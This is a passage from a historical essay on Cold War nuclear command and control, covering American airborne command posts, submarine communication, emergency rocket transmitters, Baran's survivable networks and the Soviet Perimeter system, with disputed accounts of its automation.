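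The EC-135 was also cramped, with about 900 square feet of floor space. Wainstein and colleagues describe it as little more than a platform for receiving, reformatting and retransmitting emergency messages. Its staff could not work out which enemy targets had survived or plan new attacks. This hardly mattered for a single retaliatory strike, but it was a serious defect once presidents wanted to be able to fight a limited nuclear war and then stop it.

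### Launching missiles from the air

Until 1967 the general aboard Looking Glass could only order launch crews on the ground to fire the land-based missiles. If those crews were dead, the missiles would have stayed in their silos.

Each Minuteman squadron had 50 missiles in separate silos and five underground control centres, all linked by buried cables. Adkins explains in *ICBM Command and Control* that every point on the network repeated every command, so a signal could get around a cut cable. Any centre could monitor and command any missile in the squadron, and any two could launch all 50. This protected the squadron well against losing one or two centres. But an attacker who could not destroy 50 silos might still destroy five control centres. In the mid-1960s the Air Force learned that the centres were unexpectedly vulnerable to ground shock from nuclear explosions.

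The remedy was the Airborne Launch Control System, which let a crew in the air send commands directly to the silos. A crew first launched a Minuteman this way on 17 April 1967, in a test at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Boensch's account and AFCEA's *Modernizing the Airborne Nuclear Launch System*, which describes the version now in use, give the main steps:

1. The ground crews are destroyed, or they give the airborne crew access to the missiles.
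2. The aircraft receives a launch order from the national leadership.
3. The launch system on board authenticates the order.
4. From within line of sight, the aircraft transmits the launch commands to the silos by ultra-high-frequency radio.

The first step guarded against a rogue crew. In peacetime, the airborne crews had no access to nuclear-armed missiles except for tests, so they could not simply fly over Montana and fire them.

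The accounts differ on whether an airborne crew could take over after all five control centres were destroyed. Wainstein and colleagues, describing the system as it stood in the 1960s, wrote that the aircraft needed the cooperation of at least one surviving centre. On Boensch's account, the airborne crew could take over once the ground crews were destroyed. Later equipment may have removed the earlier requirement. If it did not, the system would have failed when all five centres were lost, which is when it was most needed. The later arrangement has a different weakness, because the equipment at a silo must distinguish a destroyed control centre from one cut off by a fault. If it treats a cut-off centre as destroyed, the ground crew no longer serves as a safeguard, and preventing a wrongful launch depends on the codes and the authentication of the order.

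Looking Glass also faced a time limit. An aircraft could command only one missile squadron at a time, so Looking Glass would have needed several hours to visit every missile base in turn, perhaps through fallout. From 1970, a dedicated aircraft squadron in South Dakota divided the missile fields with Looking Glass. One of its aircraft covered the fields in South Dakota and Wyoming, another covered Montana, and a third covered the two fields in North Dakota. Looking Glass covered the field in Missouri, and a fourth aircraft from the squadron stood by as a spare.

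The Air Force still tests this equipment. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists a yearly launch commanded from the air, simulated launches twice a year, and a separate check of the links between air and ground. The military has one figure for crews receiving and acting on an order and another for the reliability of the weapons, but it does not combine them, so the overall chance of success is unknown.

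An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles today, says the Minuteman system has "no single points of failure". In 2010 a fault disrupted communications with 50 missiles at once. According to DVIDS's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, officials said the airborne launch centre would have taken over in a real emergency. The officer's claim is therefore true only if an aircraft is already flying or has time to take off.

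### The president's own aircraft

The National Emergency Airborne Command Post was meant to carry the president, as Looking Glass carried a general. In January 1961 the Air Force proposed that when warning of an attack came, the president and senior officials go by helicopter to a nearby airfield and be in the air and clear of Washington within 15 minutes. That was how much warning it expected from its new missile-detection radars. The aircraft would circle to the west until the first strikes were over, then head for a surviving post on the ground. Converted KC-135s soon stood ready day and night at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside the capital.

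Under the plan, the president would spend all the warning time traveling, and a submarine's missile could arrive before the trip ended. A president could have left earlier, during the crisis that would probably precede a war, but Wainstein and colleagues note that national leaders had not moved to an alternate post in any earlier crisis, including the Cuban missile crisis. Staying made sense, because a president who is still trying to prevent a war needs advisers, telephones and diplomats, which are all in Washington. Leaving might also have convinced the public and Moscow that war was coming.

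Officials also worried that a leader who did leave would choose the wrong refuge. One senior Pentagon official warned against making the bunker at Fort Ritchie more attractive than the aircraft, because choosing the bunker "would guarantee suicide".

In 1971 the Pentagon chose the Boeing 747 to replace its existing command aircraft, after its first choice, the C-5A military transport, had become expensive and politically controversial. The Strategic Air Command wanted the new aircraft to carry a battle staff of 30 to 40, computers and a satellite terminal. The version now in service, the E-4B, first flew in June 1978, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*. The larger cabin had room for more staff and equipment, but the president still had to reach the runway. If he died on the way, the crew would have had no order to send unless they could find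 a successor or an officer with predelegated authority.

### Soviet reserve posts

Soviet planners relied more on layers of command posts and on having time to prepare during a crisis. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes these layers. With enough time, members of the leadership could move to a hardened command station in the Moscow region. Airborne and rail-based command posts could also deploy. The Soviet Union began building a very strongly protected reserve post for the General Staff under Yamantau, a mountain in the southern Urals, from which officers could control the nuclear forces after the main centres had been destroyed.

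The evidence for these posts varies a good deal:

| What the account describes | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A network of reserve command posts | Work by Blair and Yarynich, partly based on interviews |
| Airborne and rail-based posts in a crisis | The same kind of source, which presents them as something Moscow could deploy |
| An underground site at Yamantau, 35 kilometres from the town of Beloretsk | Russian newspaper reports of 1992 and 1997 |
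| The site still unfinished in 1997 | The 1997 newspaper report |
| Officers at Yamantau ordering retaliation if the leaders were dead | Inference, which the account calls "quite possible" |

It is fairly certain that the Soviet Union had reserve command posts, but much less certain how many would have worked on a given day.

If the account is right, the mobile posts were weakest against a surprise attack in peacetime, which was the case Looking Glass flew every day to cover. Soviet plans assumed that a serious crisis would come first. This assumption was reasonable and avoided decades of continuous flying, but activating the reserve posts was part of going on high alert, which the Americans could read as preparation for an attack. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might have had to choose between leaving their command exposed and frightening the Americans. American presidents did not face that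 choice with Looking Glass, because its routine flights over Nebraska looked the same in a crisis as on any other day.

### What remains in service

The United States has not kept Looking Glass in the air continuously since 1990, when the Air Force changed to irregular flights and kept the aircraft on ground alert the rest of the time. The post's survival therefore again depended partly on warning of an attack. On 1 October 1998 the mission passed to the Navy's E-6B, which also relays orders to submarines. The E-6B carries a battle staff from several services, led by a general or an admiral, and equipment for launching Minuteman missiles.

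Four E-4Bs still serve as the flying headquarters for the national leadership. In April 2024 the Air Force announced a $13 billion contract, running to July 2036, for their successor, the E-4C, as Rosenberg reported in *US Air Force awards Sierra Nevada Corporation contract to build Survivable Airborne Operations Center*. The E-4C is a converted Boeing 747-8. One made its first test flight on 7 August 2025, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that tests were to continue through 2026, before the command equipment was installed. Deliveries are due to run until 2036, so the E-4Bs will have to stay in service for years.

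The future of Looking Glass is less settled. The Navy is replacing the E-6B with a version of the C-130J, a propeller-driven transport, and the Air Force is considering whether to take the mission back. The Air Force is also developing a new airborne system for launching the missiles.

Edelman wants the United States to fully fund its mobile command posts, because Russia and China know where the fixed ones are and would probably destroy them in any decapitation strike. Both countries have invested in deep underground posts of their own.

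Airborne command posts still depended on bases on the ground. The EC-135s could fly for about 15 hours without refuelling, and later for 20, or operate for about ten days by alternating between the air and the ground. Every landing required a usable runway, fuel and ground crew. Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981), in *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the US Congress, did not expect these to be available after a nuclear exchange. Aerial refuelling would not have removed the need for bases, since tankers need airfields too. Crews also tire, and Looking Glass stayed up for 29 years only because a fresh aircraft and crew could always relieve the last one, usually from the base an attacker would most have wanted to destroy. The aircraft could have given the survivors perhaps a day to send a retaliatory order, but probably could not have let them direct a war lasting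 weeks.

Hamre and colleagues examined putting command posts in trucks, which could operate for longer than aircraft. Some would always be on the road, moving secretly and at random, and more would join them in a crisis. They would work alongside the aircraft at first and take over as the aircraft had to land. A truck can stop without a runway and wait for days, but it cannot hold the staff or equipment of a 747, and it has little protection if an enemy learns where it is. Adkins later raised the similar possibility of giving the Minuteman force mobile launch centres, which would cost less to run than the aircraft and operate for longer. They would have to leave their bases before the fighting started, so they too would depend on someone recognising the danger in time.

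## Getting the order to silos, bombers and submarines

A general in a surviving command post with a valid order still has to get it to crews scattered over a continent and two oceans. The emergency action message can be very short because it only has to name a plan that the crews already have. Hamre and colleagues explain that its coding shows the sender's authority and lets the receiving officer check it. The forces stood ready to execute any message that met the rigid format, so the United States could send the same order by every route that still worked.

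Most of the links were reliable in only one direction, so the general could not count on hearing that anyone had received the order. His best course was to repeat it on every channel for as long as his aircraft and radios lasted.

### Silos and bombers

Missile crews were the easiest to reach, because their control centres stayed in one place. An aircraft overhead could talk to them by ultra-high-frequency (UHF) radio, which needed a line of sight. The SWLing Post's *The Cold War-Era Survivable Low-Frequency Communication System (SLFCS)* (2025) describes an Air Force backup that didn't, which used immense towers and buried loop antennas. Low-frequency waves follow the ground and also travel long distances between the ground and the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. A buried antenna could survive an explosion that flattened a tower, so the crews might well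 have been able to listen after the towers that served them were destroyed. If the crews were dead, the Airborne Launch Control System could take their place.

Bombers were harder to reach because by the time the order came they might have been thousands of kilometres to the north, far beyond the horizon of any aircraft over Nebraska. High-frequency (HF) radio, or short wave, covers such distances by bouncing off the ionosphere, but nuclear explosions disturb the ionosphere and could have blacked out HF for hours. Satellites avoided that problem, but the Soviet Union had been testing an anti-satellite weapon since the late 1960s. All three packages of improvements that Hamre and colleagues compared included very-low-frequency receivers for the bombers.

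The order also had to reach the bombers by a deadline, because they would turn back without it. This rule was a good safeguard against accidental war, but it meant an enemy could send the bombers home by jamming their radios for long enough.

### Reaching a submerged submarine

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it drives currents that use up the wave's energy. The skin depth is the distance over which the wave's strength falls to 37 percent (1/e) of its starting value. In metres, it is about 503/√(σf), where f is the frequency in hertz and σ is the conductivity of the water, about 4 siemens per metre for the sea.

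| Radio band | Example | Skin depth in seawater |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra high frequency (UHF) | 300 megahertz | Less than 2 centimetres |
| High frequency (HF) | 10 megahertz | 8 centimetres |
| Very low frequency (VLF) | 20 kilohertz | 1.8 metres |
| Extremely low frequency (ELF) | 80 hertz | 28 metres |

VLF signals reach a depth of about 60 feet, or 18 metres, according to SlashGear's *Here's What Makes The US Navy's New Doomsday Plane So Special*. That is ten skin depths for a 20-kilohertz signal, which has about a 25,000th of the strength there that it had just below the surface. If the transmitter is powerful, the signal can still be received after that loss. A 10-megahertz signal would weaken as much in less than a metre.

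Low frequencies carry information very slowly, which is tolerable for a short coded order, and they need enormous antennas. A 20-kilohertz wave is 15 kilometres long, and an efficient antenna has to be a fair fraction of that length. The United States had eight large VLF stations on land, which sent messages to submarines and missile control centres. An attacker with thousands of warheads could easily have spared enough to target all eight.

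The Navy's answer was to put the transmitter in an aircraft and trail the antenna behind it. Its own laboratory had shown in 1960 that this was feasible, as the Naval Air Development Center's *TACAMO Strategic Communications System Development at the NAVAIRDEVCEN* (1984) recounts. The name TACAMO comes from the order that an admiral gave the lieutenant in charge of the project: "Take charge and move out". An order passed through the aircraft as follows:

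1. The aircraft received the message from an airborne command post, the alternate headquarters in Maryland, a satellite or a rocket.
2. Equipment on board sorted the message by security and priority, then displayed, formatted and stored it.
3. A transmitting terminal encrypted the message and coded it to resist jamming.
4. The pilot slowed almost to a stall and flew a tight circle every two or three minutes, so that the wire hung close to vertical.
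5. A 200-kilowatt transmitter sent the message through two trailing wires, one five miles long and the other two.
6. The submarine picked it up through an external antenna, at a very low data rate.

Bisher, who worked on the programme as a junior engineer in the early 1980s, describes the circling and gives the length of the wires in *TACAMO*. The aircraft often landed at a different airfield from the one they had left, and flew random patterns to mislead anyone watching. Each flight lasted about ten and a half hours.

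The Navy intended TACAMO as a stopgap until it could build Sanguine, a land-based ELF transmitter that would have reached submarines at much greater depths and resisted both jamming and the electromagnetic pulse. By 1975 Soviet missiles had become more accurate and carried several warheads each, and the Navy no longer expected Sanguine to survive them, so TACAMO became permanent. *The Navy's Strategic Communications Systems* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, said the Navy considered TACAMO its only survivable link to the missile submarines.

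This was a narrow basis for the most survivable part of the arsenal, and it may have been narrower in the Pacific than in the Atlantic. Bisher recalls one aircraft always flying over each ocean, with others on the ground at 15 minutes' notice. But Hamre and colleagues, writing in 1981, mention continuous flights only over the Atlantic, and in 1984 the Navy's laboratory gave airborne coverage of the Pacific as a reason for needing a new aircraft. These two documents date from the time and agree, so the submarines in the Pacific probably depended for years on aircraft that had to take off on warning.

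### A transmitter on top of a missile

By 1961 the Strategic Air Command was planning for the loss of its command posts both on the ground and in the air. That September it issued a requirement for the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a rocket that would carry a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. The version that went into Minuteman silos worked like this:

1. A launch crew at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri used a special console in its control centre to load a recorded order into the missile's payload.
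2. The crew launched the missile. If it could not, a crew in an airborne command post could do so by radio.
3. The missile climbed on a very steep path, and the payload separated from it.
4. Two UHF transmitters broadcast the recording for up to 30 minutes to every bomber, missile crew and relay aircraft within line of sight.
5. The crews who heard it checked its codes, as they would for any other order. TACAMO aircraft passed it on to the submarines at very low frequency, since UHF could not enter the sea.

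The payload was about eight feet long, weighed some 875 pounds and could use any one of ten secret frequencies, according to TWZ's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes When Nothing Else Was Left*. TWZ also repeats a suggestion that the silos might have picked up the code and launched automatically if the missile crews were dead. It offers this as something "one would imagine", and the Air Force's public histories do not describe it. On the published evidence, only the broadcast was automatic, while people chose the order, launched the rocket and decided whether the message was genuine.

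The rocket's advantage was its height. A UHF transmitter at height h can reach the ground out to a distance

d = R·arccos(R/(R + h)),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. An aircraft at 10 kilometres reaches about 360 kilometres. A rocket at 1,000 kilometres reaches about 3,400. From above Missouri that takes in every American missile field and most of Canada, and a bomber flying at 10 kilometres could hear the rocket from some 360 kilometres further away still. Covering the same ground by relay would take a long chain of aircraft, all of which would have to be flying at the time.

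The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* and other official accounts do not give the rocket's greatest height, but the length of the broadcast allows an estimate. A payload that goes straight up to 1,000 kilometres returns to the ground in about 17 minutes. In a 1974 test, the US Pacific Command heard the message clearly for 22 minutes, so that rocket must have gone higher or travelled a long way sideways. A vertical flight lasting 30 minutes would peak at about 2,300 kilometres, where the signal's reach is about 4,750 kilometres. An ordinary intercontinental missile also flies for about 30 minutes but peaks at roughly 1,200 kilometres, because it also travels across the Earth. A steep flight probably peaked between these two heights. The peak would have been higher if the payload began to broadcast only at the top of its path, which is where Hill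 Air Force Base's *ERCS System* puts the separation.

The first version was much cruder. The Air Force tested it on a small rocket, the Blue Scout Junior, on 31 May 1962. On 11 July 1963 the Strategic Air Command declared three launch sites operational, at Wisner, West Point and Tekamah in Nebraska, according to FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)* (1998). All three towns are near Omaha, where the command had the headquarters that the system was meant to outlast. The rockets were unprotected. They stood on trailers, so crews could in theory have moved them, but they had to be fired from the open.

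The command had seen the problem by June 1962, a year before the Nebraska sites opened, when it proposed putting the transmitters on Minuteman missiles in hardened silos. That version was first tested on 13 December 1966, and an airborne crew launched one of the missiles by radio in April 1967. The Minuteman version entered service on 10 October 1967, and the Nebraska sites closed that December. It started with six missiles according to the museum and ten according to Hill. By the mid-1980s there were as many as twelve.

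The silos protected the rockets from a near miss, but all the rockets were in one missile squadron at one base. Soviet planners would have targeted those silos in any attack on the American missile force. As Soviet warheads became more accurate, the system came to depend on somebody putting a valid order on a rocket and launching it before the heavier strike arrived, perhaps 30 minutes after the first warning.

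The Air Force shut the system down in September and October 1991, after President George H. W. Bush ended the standing nuclear alert. The museum adds that secure communications satellites had made it unnecessary. In peacetime a satellite is better because it is always available and can carry messages both ways. But an enemy can track a satellite for years and prepare to attack or jam it. The rocket's transmitter would not be in space until it was needed, so an enemy could not target it there in advance.

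### Paul Baran's networks

The rocket gave the United States half an hour of broadcasting. In 1959 Paul Baran, an engineer who had just joined RAND, began work on a network that could keep operating much longer. He explained his reasons in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990). Planners at the time used "minimal essential communications" to mean a single teleprinter channel on which the president could order the forces to fire or hold their fire. Baran thought that leaders who were sure they could reach their forces after an attack would have less reason to rush to launch before one. He published eleven volumes of the work openly, partly because he believed Americans would be safer if the Soviet Union had such a network too.

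Baran's first scheme used ordinary AM broadcasting stations. In daytime their signals travel along the ground, so a disturbance in the ionosphere does not affect them. Each station would repeat the order to its neighbours until the order had spread across the country. The generals replied that this might be enough for the president, but that they had much more to say to one another. Baran then designed a network with far more capacity.

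He began with the network's shape. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, so a single bomb on the hub cuts all the stations off from each other. A decentralised network joins several hubs, and a handful of bombs will break it up. A distributed network looks like a fishing net. Each station connects to several neighbours and none is a hub, so a message can travel around the damage.

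To find out how many links such a net requires, Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, compared networks by their "redundancy level". Level 1 is the smallest number of links that will join all the stations, about one per station, and level 3 has three times as many. Each link has two ends, so a station inside a level 3 network has about six links, and one inside a level 4 network has eight. He simulated a square grid of 324 stations, destroyed each station with a given probability, and counted how many of the original stations were both intact and still connected to the largest surviving group.

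At level 3 the network did almost as well as any network could. If an attack destroyed half the stations, nearly all the surviving stations could still communicate with one another. Links beyond level 3 or 4 added little. With every station intact, the network hardly suffered even when links were out of action half the time. But a network would withstand increasingly heavy attacks only up to a certain point and then fail quickly, so a designer who underestimated the attack might be left with very few stations able to communicate.

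These results assumed that the network could find any surviving route. Baran found that a simpler method, giving each pair of stations three separate routes in advance, did much worse. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose each route passes through ten relay stations and each station has an 80 percent chance of surviving. A whole route survives 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), and at least one of the three survives only 29 percent of the time. A network that chooses its route after the attack can combine the surviving pieces of all three.

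To make that possible, Baran cut messories into standard blocks of about 1,024 bits. Each block carried its destination, its origin and the number of times stations had passed it on. No central station controlled the network. Each station used the counts on incoming blocks to find which of its links offered the shortest way back to each origin. If the best link was busy or destroyed, the station immediately used the next best. In a simulation, 49 stations that began with no knowledge of one another were routing messages efficiently within half a second.

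### What the United States built instead

RAND formally recommended the network to the Air Force on 30 August 1965. The Air Force and an outside review supported it, but AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance lines, insisted that it could not work. The final obstacle was that the job legally belonged to the Defense Communications Agency, which the Defense Department had created in 1960 to bring the services' long-distance networks together. Baran thought the agency had almost no understanding of digital technology and would make a mess of the project. In 1966, he and a friend in the Pentagon's budget office agreed that no network was better than a failed one, which would have discredited the idea for years.

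The Advanced Research Projects Agency used the same principles in the ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969 and led to the internet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997), the agency built the network so that researchers could share computers, not to carry nuclear orders. The popular story that the internet began as a system for surviving nuclear war therefore fits Baran's motives but not the agency's.

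A network closer to Baran's ideas reached the nuclear forces two decades after he had them. In 1981 the Air Force hired GTE to build the Ground Wave Emergency Network (GWEN), with a planned 240 sites, according to computer.rip's *the Essex GWEN site* (2023). GWEN sent messages in packets, as Baran's later design did, but carried them by ground wave from tower to tower, much like his first scheme with the AM stations. computer.rip traces GWEN's packet methods to an existing military message network, so Baran's influence may have been indirect.

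The National Research Council's *Assessment of the Possible Health Effects of Ground Wave Emergency Network* (1993) describes how the network worked. A command post, on the ground or in the air, sent the order by UHF to a nearby relay station. The order then passed between unmanned relay towers, each 299 feet high and 150 to 200 miles from the next, and receivers at bomber bases and missile control centres picked it up. A signal would have needed roughly 13 to 17 hops to cross the country, which would have taken about half a minute at one hop every two seconds, the shortest interval between a tower's transmissions.

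The towers stood so close together because the ground absorbs the signal. Over 200 miles, absorption alone cuts the signal to a tenth of its strength where the soil absorbs the most, but by only about 5 percent where it absorbs the least.

The Air Force designed the network to work through a high-altitude explosion and its electromagnetic pulse. It would have fared much worse against warheads aimed at the towers. By 1993 the Air Force had built or was testing only a partial version with 56 relay towers. Most of the sites stayed in use until about 2000. The network could not reach submarines, and it could reach bombers only at their bases.

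### Why five channels are worth less than they seem

With relay aircraft, rockets, satellites, ground towers and VLF stations, the United States seemed to have plenty of ways to send an order. An invented example shows how much that could be worth. Suppose there are five channels and each has a 30 percent chance of surviving. None of them is much good alone, but if they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is

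1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 percent.

Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of a single event that disables all five channels. The chance that the order gets through then falls from 83 to 67 percent. Adding channels helps less and less. Ten would raise the chance to 78 percent, and no number of them could raise it above 80.

Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, had made the same point in general terms. The benefit of redundancy grows exponentially, but only if the planner chooses spare parts that an attack will disable independently of one another. His simulations assumed this independence too, deciding each station's survival separately and at random. But several real threats could have disabled many stations or links together. One electromagnetic pulse could cover the whole country, a disturbed ionosphere would have affected every HF link that crossed it, and one jamming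 campaign could have covered many frequencies. Hamre and colleagues added that the military, to save money in peacetime, had concentrated more and more functions at fewer and fewer sites, so losing one site might stop several channels at once.

A count of channels can also mislead when they all depend on the same link. The TACAMO aircraft could receive an order by satellite, by rocket or from several command posts, but after an attack on the shore stations, all of those routes led through the same aircraft. Suppose the five channels in the example were five ways of reaching TACAMO, and the aircraft had a 70 percent chance of surviving and transmitting. Even without any common failure, the submarine would get its order only 58 percent of the time (0.83 × 0.7). A sixth route to the aircraft would raise that by about 4 percentage points, while a second aircraft, equally likely to survive and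 as easy to reach, would raise it by about 17. Anyone judging such a system should trace each route all the way to the crew to find where the routes meet.

### Soviet channels

Less is known about the Soviet side, and this account relies on American writers, not Soviet documents. *U.S. and Soviet Strategic Command and Control* (Lippold, 1989), a thesis by a US naval officer, lists satellites in three kinds of orbit, along with links based on land, at sea and in the air. One group, the Molniya satellites, followed elongated orbits that kept them high over the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. This suited the Soviet Union because its territory and submarine bases lay far north, where a satellite above the equator appears low in the sky or not at all.

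The Soviet Union relied more than the United States did on large land-based transmitters to reach its submarines. According to Bisher, the Soviets took over Goliath, a huge German VLF station whose signals had reached submerged U-boats off Cape Town, in 1945 and later developed a powerful ELF transmitter near Murmansk. An ELF signal can reach a deep-running submarine, but it is so slow that it is better suited to telling the boat to come up and listen on another channel than to sending a full order. This was a serious limit for a Soviet captain, who also needed release codes from the centre. The Murmansk transmitter was also as easy to find and destroy as Sanguine would have been.

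The Soviet Union also had command rockets, which carried transmitters in place of warheads and formed part of Perimeter.

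## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating without the leadership

Besides the command rockets, Perimeter consisted of a permission that the supreme commander could give in advance, a protected command post with a small crew, sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and receivers that let missiles launch without their own crews. Most public information about it comes from interviews with retired Soviet officers and engineers, who disagree about whether a human had to make the final decision.

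### Why Moscow built it

The Soviet Union made it very hard to launch a missile without Moscow's consent. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, reports, based on an interview, that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact (*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025). General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser to the chief of the General Staff, recalled that after building the safeguards the planners turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on conversations with Soviet officials.

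The Soviet Union needed a guarantee that it could retaliate because its strategy was to ride out an attack first, as a high-level commission had recommended in the second half of the 1960s. Retaliation would not have required many surviving weapons. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Firing them, however, would have required an order and release codes from Moscow.

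The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s. NATO was then preparing to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. But the first Pershings arrived in December 1983, and Blair dates Perimeter to the 1970s in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). The new missiles therefore added urgency to a project already under way.

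Perimeter let Soviet leaders keep launch authority and codes until a crisis, then pass them to one protected post. Moscow could instead have given its field commanders standing permission to use nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower had, but that would have meant trusting many officers with the authority and codes for years.

### From permission to launch

Putting the main accounts together, Perimeter would have worked in six steps:

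1. **Permission.** In a crisis, or on warning of an attack, the supreme commander authorizes a reserve command post to retaliate if he is lost. He would probably do this when he issued the preliminary command, which connects the links that carry launch orders.
2. **Loss of contact.** Equipment at the post establishes that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post no longer answer.
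3. **Explosions.** Sensors register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory from their light, ground shock, radiation or air pressure.
4. **The order.** The post produces a launch order with the unlock codes and sends it through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
5. **The command rockets.** The rockets record the order, take off and broadcast it over the missile fields.
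6. **Launch.** Surviving missiles receive the order and fire without any action by their local crews.

In Blair's account, the first step was for the General Staff to send what he calls a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker at Chekhov, about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes, so that an attack on the capital could not destroy them first. The bunker could then act alone. If an attack had killed the leaders before they sent the message, Perimeter would have done nothing.

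Leaders might have issued the preliminary command fairly readily. Podvig points out that it was not a launch order, so the evidence needed was "not prohibitively high".

In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson describes the next two steps as a series of if/then tests. The system first looked for signs of a nuclear explosion, then checked the links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down. The system therefore needed both signs of an explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff before it would go further.

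Accounts of the sensors differ. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Strategic Rocket Forces' control systems, described a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with Kataev, lists flash, seismic shock, radiation "or" atmospheric density. Judging the design would require knowing whether one signal was enough, because one effect of a nuclear explosion is much easier to imitate than several at once.

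Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the command rockets' silos could withstand about 3,400 pounds per square inch. This was more than eight times the strength of the improved American bunker at Fort Ritchie and more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary Soviet silos.

Sources name three different missiles as the basis of the command rocket, probably because the Soviet Union and then Russia replaced older versions over time. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the earlier versions were modified SS-17 and SS-20 missiles, and a modified SS-25 later replaced them. Blair wrote in 1993 that the rockets were in SS-17 silos and on mobile SS-25 launchers.

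The type of rocket may also explain why Blair puts the length of the broadcast at 30 minutes and the chapter on the Soviet arsenal puts it at 20 to 50. A ballistic missile stays up longest if it flies straight up. On that path, an SS-20, with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, could have stayed up for about 31 minutes, and an SS-17, with about twice the range, for about 50. Both figures assume a payload as heavy as the missile's usual warheads. A rocket that also had to travel across the missile fields would have come down sooner.

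The Soviet Union went furthest beyond American practice in the last step. American command rockets broadcast orders to crews, but Soviet ones could directly launch missiles in their silos and, according to Blair, missiles on trucks the same way. Submarines and bombers probably depended on relay stations or their own receivers, and on their crews. Launching without crews meant that the order could be carried out even if an attack killed them, but it also removed the last people who could have doubted the order.

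### The test of 13 November 1984

The best-known test of the whole chain took place on 13 November 1984. US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable in them. Blair later reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details.

The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending the activating message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to an SS-20 at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket, which carried a transmitter, took off automatically and broadcast the order from space once it was within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to the test range on the Kamchatka peninsula, in the Soviet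 Far East.

Blair does not explain the 40-minute interval, which is longer than an SS-20 could plausibly have stayed in flight. The SS-18 must therefore have launched some time after it received the order, perhaps because the system included a delay or because the testers held the missile back.

The test showed that a radio station could send a launch order to a rocket, and that the rocket could relay it to a missile, without a launch crew at the missile site. It was much weaker evidence that the system would work in a war. No nuclear explosion set off the sensors or disturbed the radio signals, and nobody in the chain had to decide whether to kill millions of people. The test also launched only one missile, while a real retaliatory strike would have needed many.

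Sources differ by about a year on when Perimeter entered service. Thompson says it came into use in 1985, and some accounts specify January. Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website. Flight tests of the command rocket reportedly continued until 1986, so the later date may mark the end of testing.

### Did a person have to decide?

People who call Perimeter "automatic" may mean that sensors collect evidence of an attack, that missiles launch without crews, or that a machine decides to retaliate. The first two appear in most accounts. Only the third would make Perimeter a doomsday machine, and the witnesses contradict each other about whether Perimeter worked that way.

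| Witness | Position | What he said | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Once switched on in a crisis, the system would launch all surviving missiles automatically | Interviewers' notes, December 1992 |
| Kataev | Senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department | Sensors could launch the command rockets after the leaders had lifted a block | Interview for the Pentagon study |
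| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he had designed the automatic trigger | The military rejected the trigger and never built it | Interviewer's notes, September 1993 |
| Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff, 1984–1990 | The command rockets existed, but the automatic trigger was too dangerous and the idea was dropped | Tape, December 1992 |
| Valery Yarynich | Officer in the Rocket Forces and General Staff who helped build Perimeter | Officers in the bunker could launch but did not have to | Press interview, March 2009 |

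Korobushin, whose job put him in a good position to know, told Hines that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". But he was arguing that America's plans to attack the Soviet leadership would have been futile, which gave him a reason to make the system sound certain to work. The only record of his words is also a summary written from notes.

Surikov's account undermines Korobushin's. He told Hines and colleagues that his institute's director and a Central Committee secretary had approved the trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin was describing a device that he had helped to stop. Surikov might have exaggerated his own part, but he had little to gain by inventing the rejection of his work.

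Kataev's support for Korobushin is weaker evidence than an independent witness's would be, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev took part. The interviewers generally tried to question people alone so that they would not influence each other, but did not manage to in this case.

Danilevich was working for Akhromeyev when, according to Surikov, the marshal rejected the automatic trigger. Danilevich said that both superpowers had considered the idea, but that it was "a dangerous business because automation is automation" and might start a nuclear war by accident. His evidence also covers the years up to 1990.

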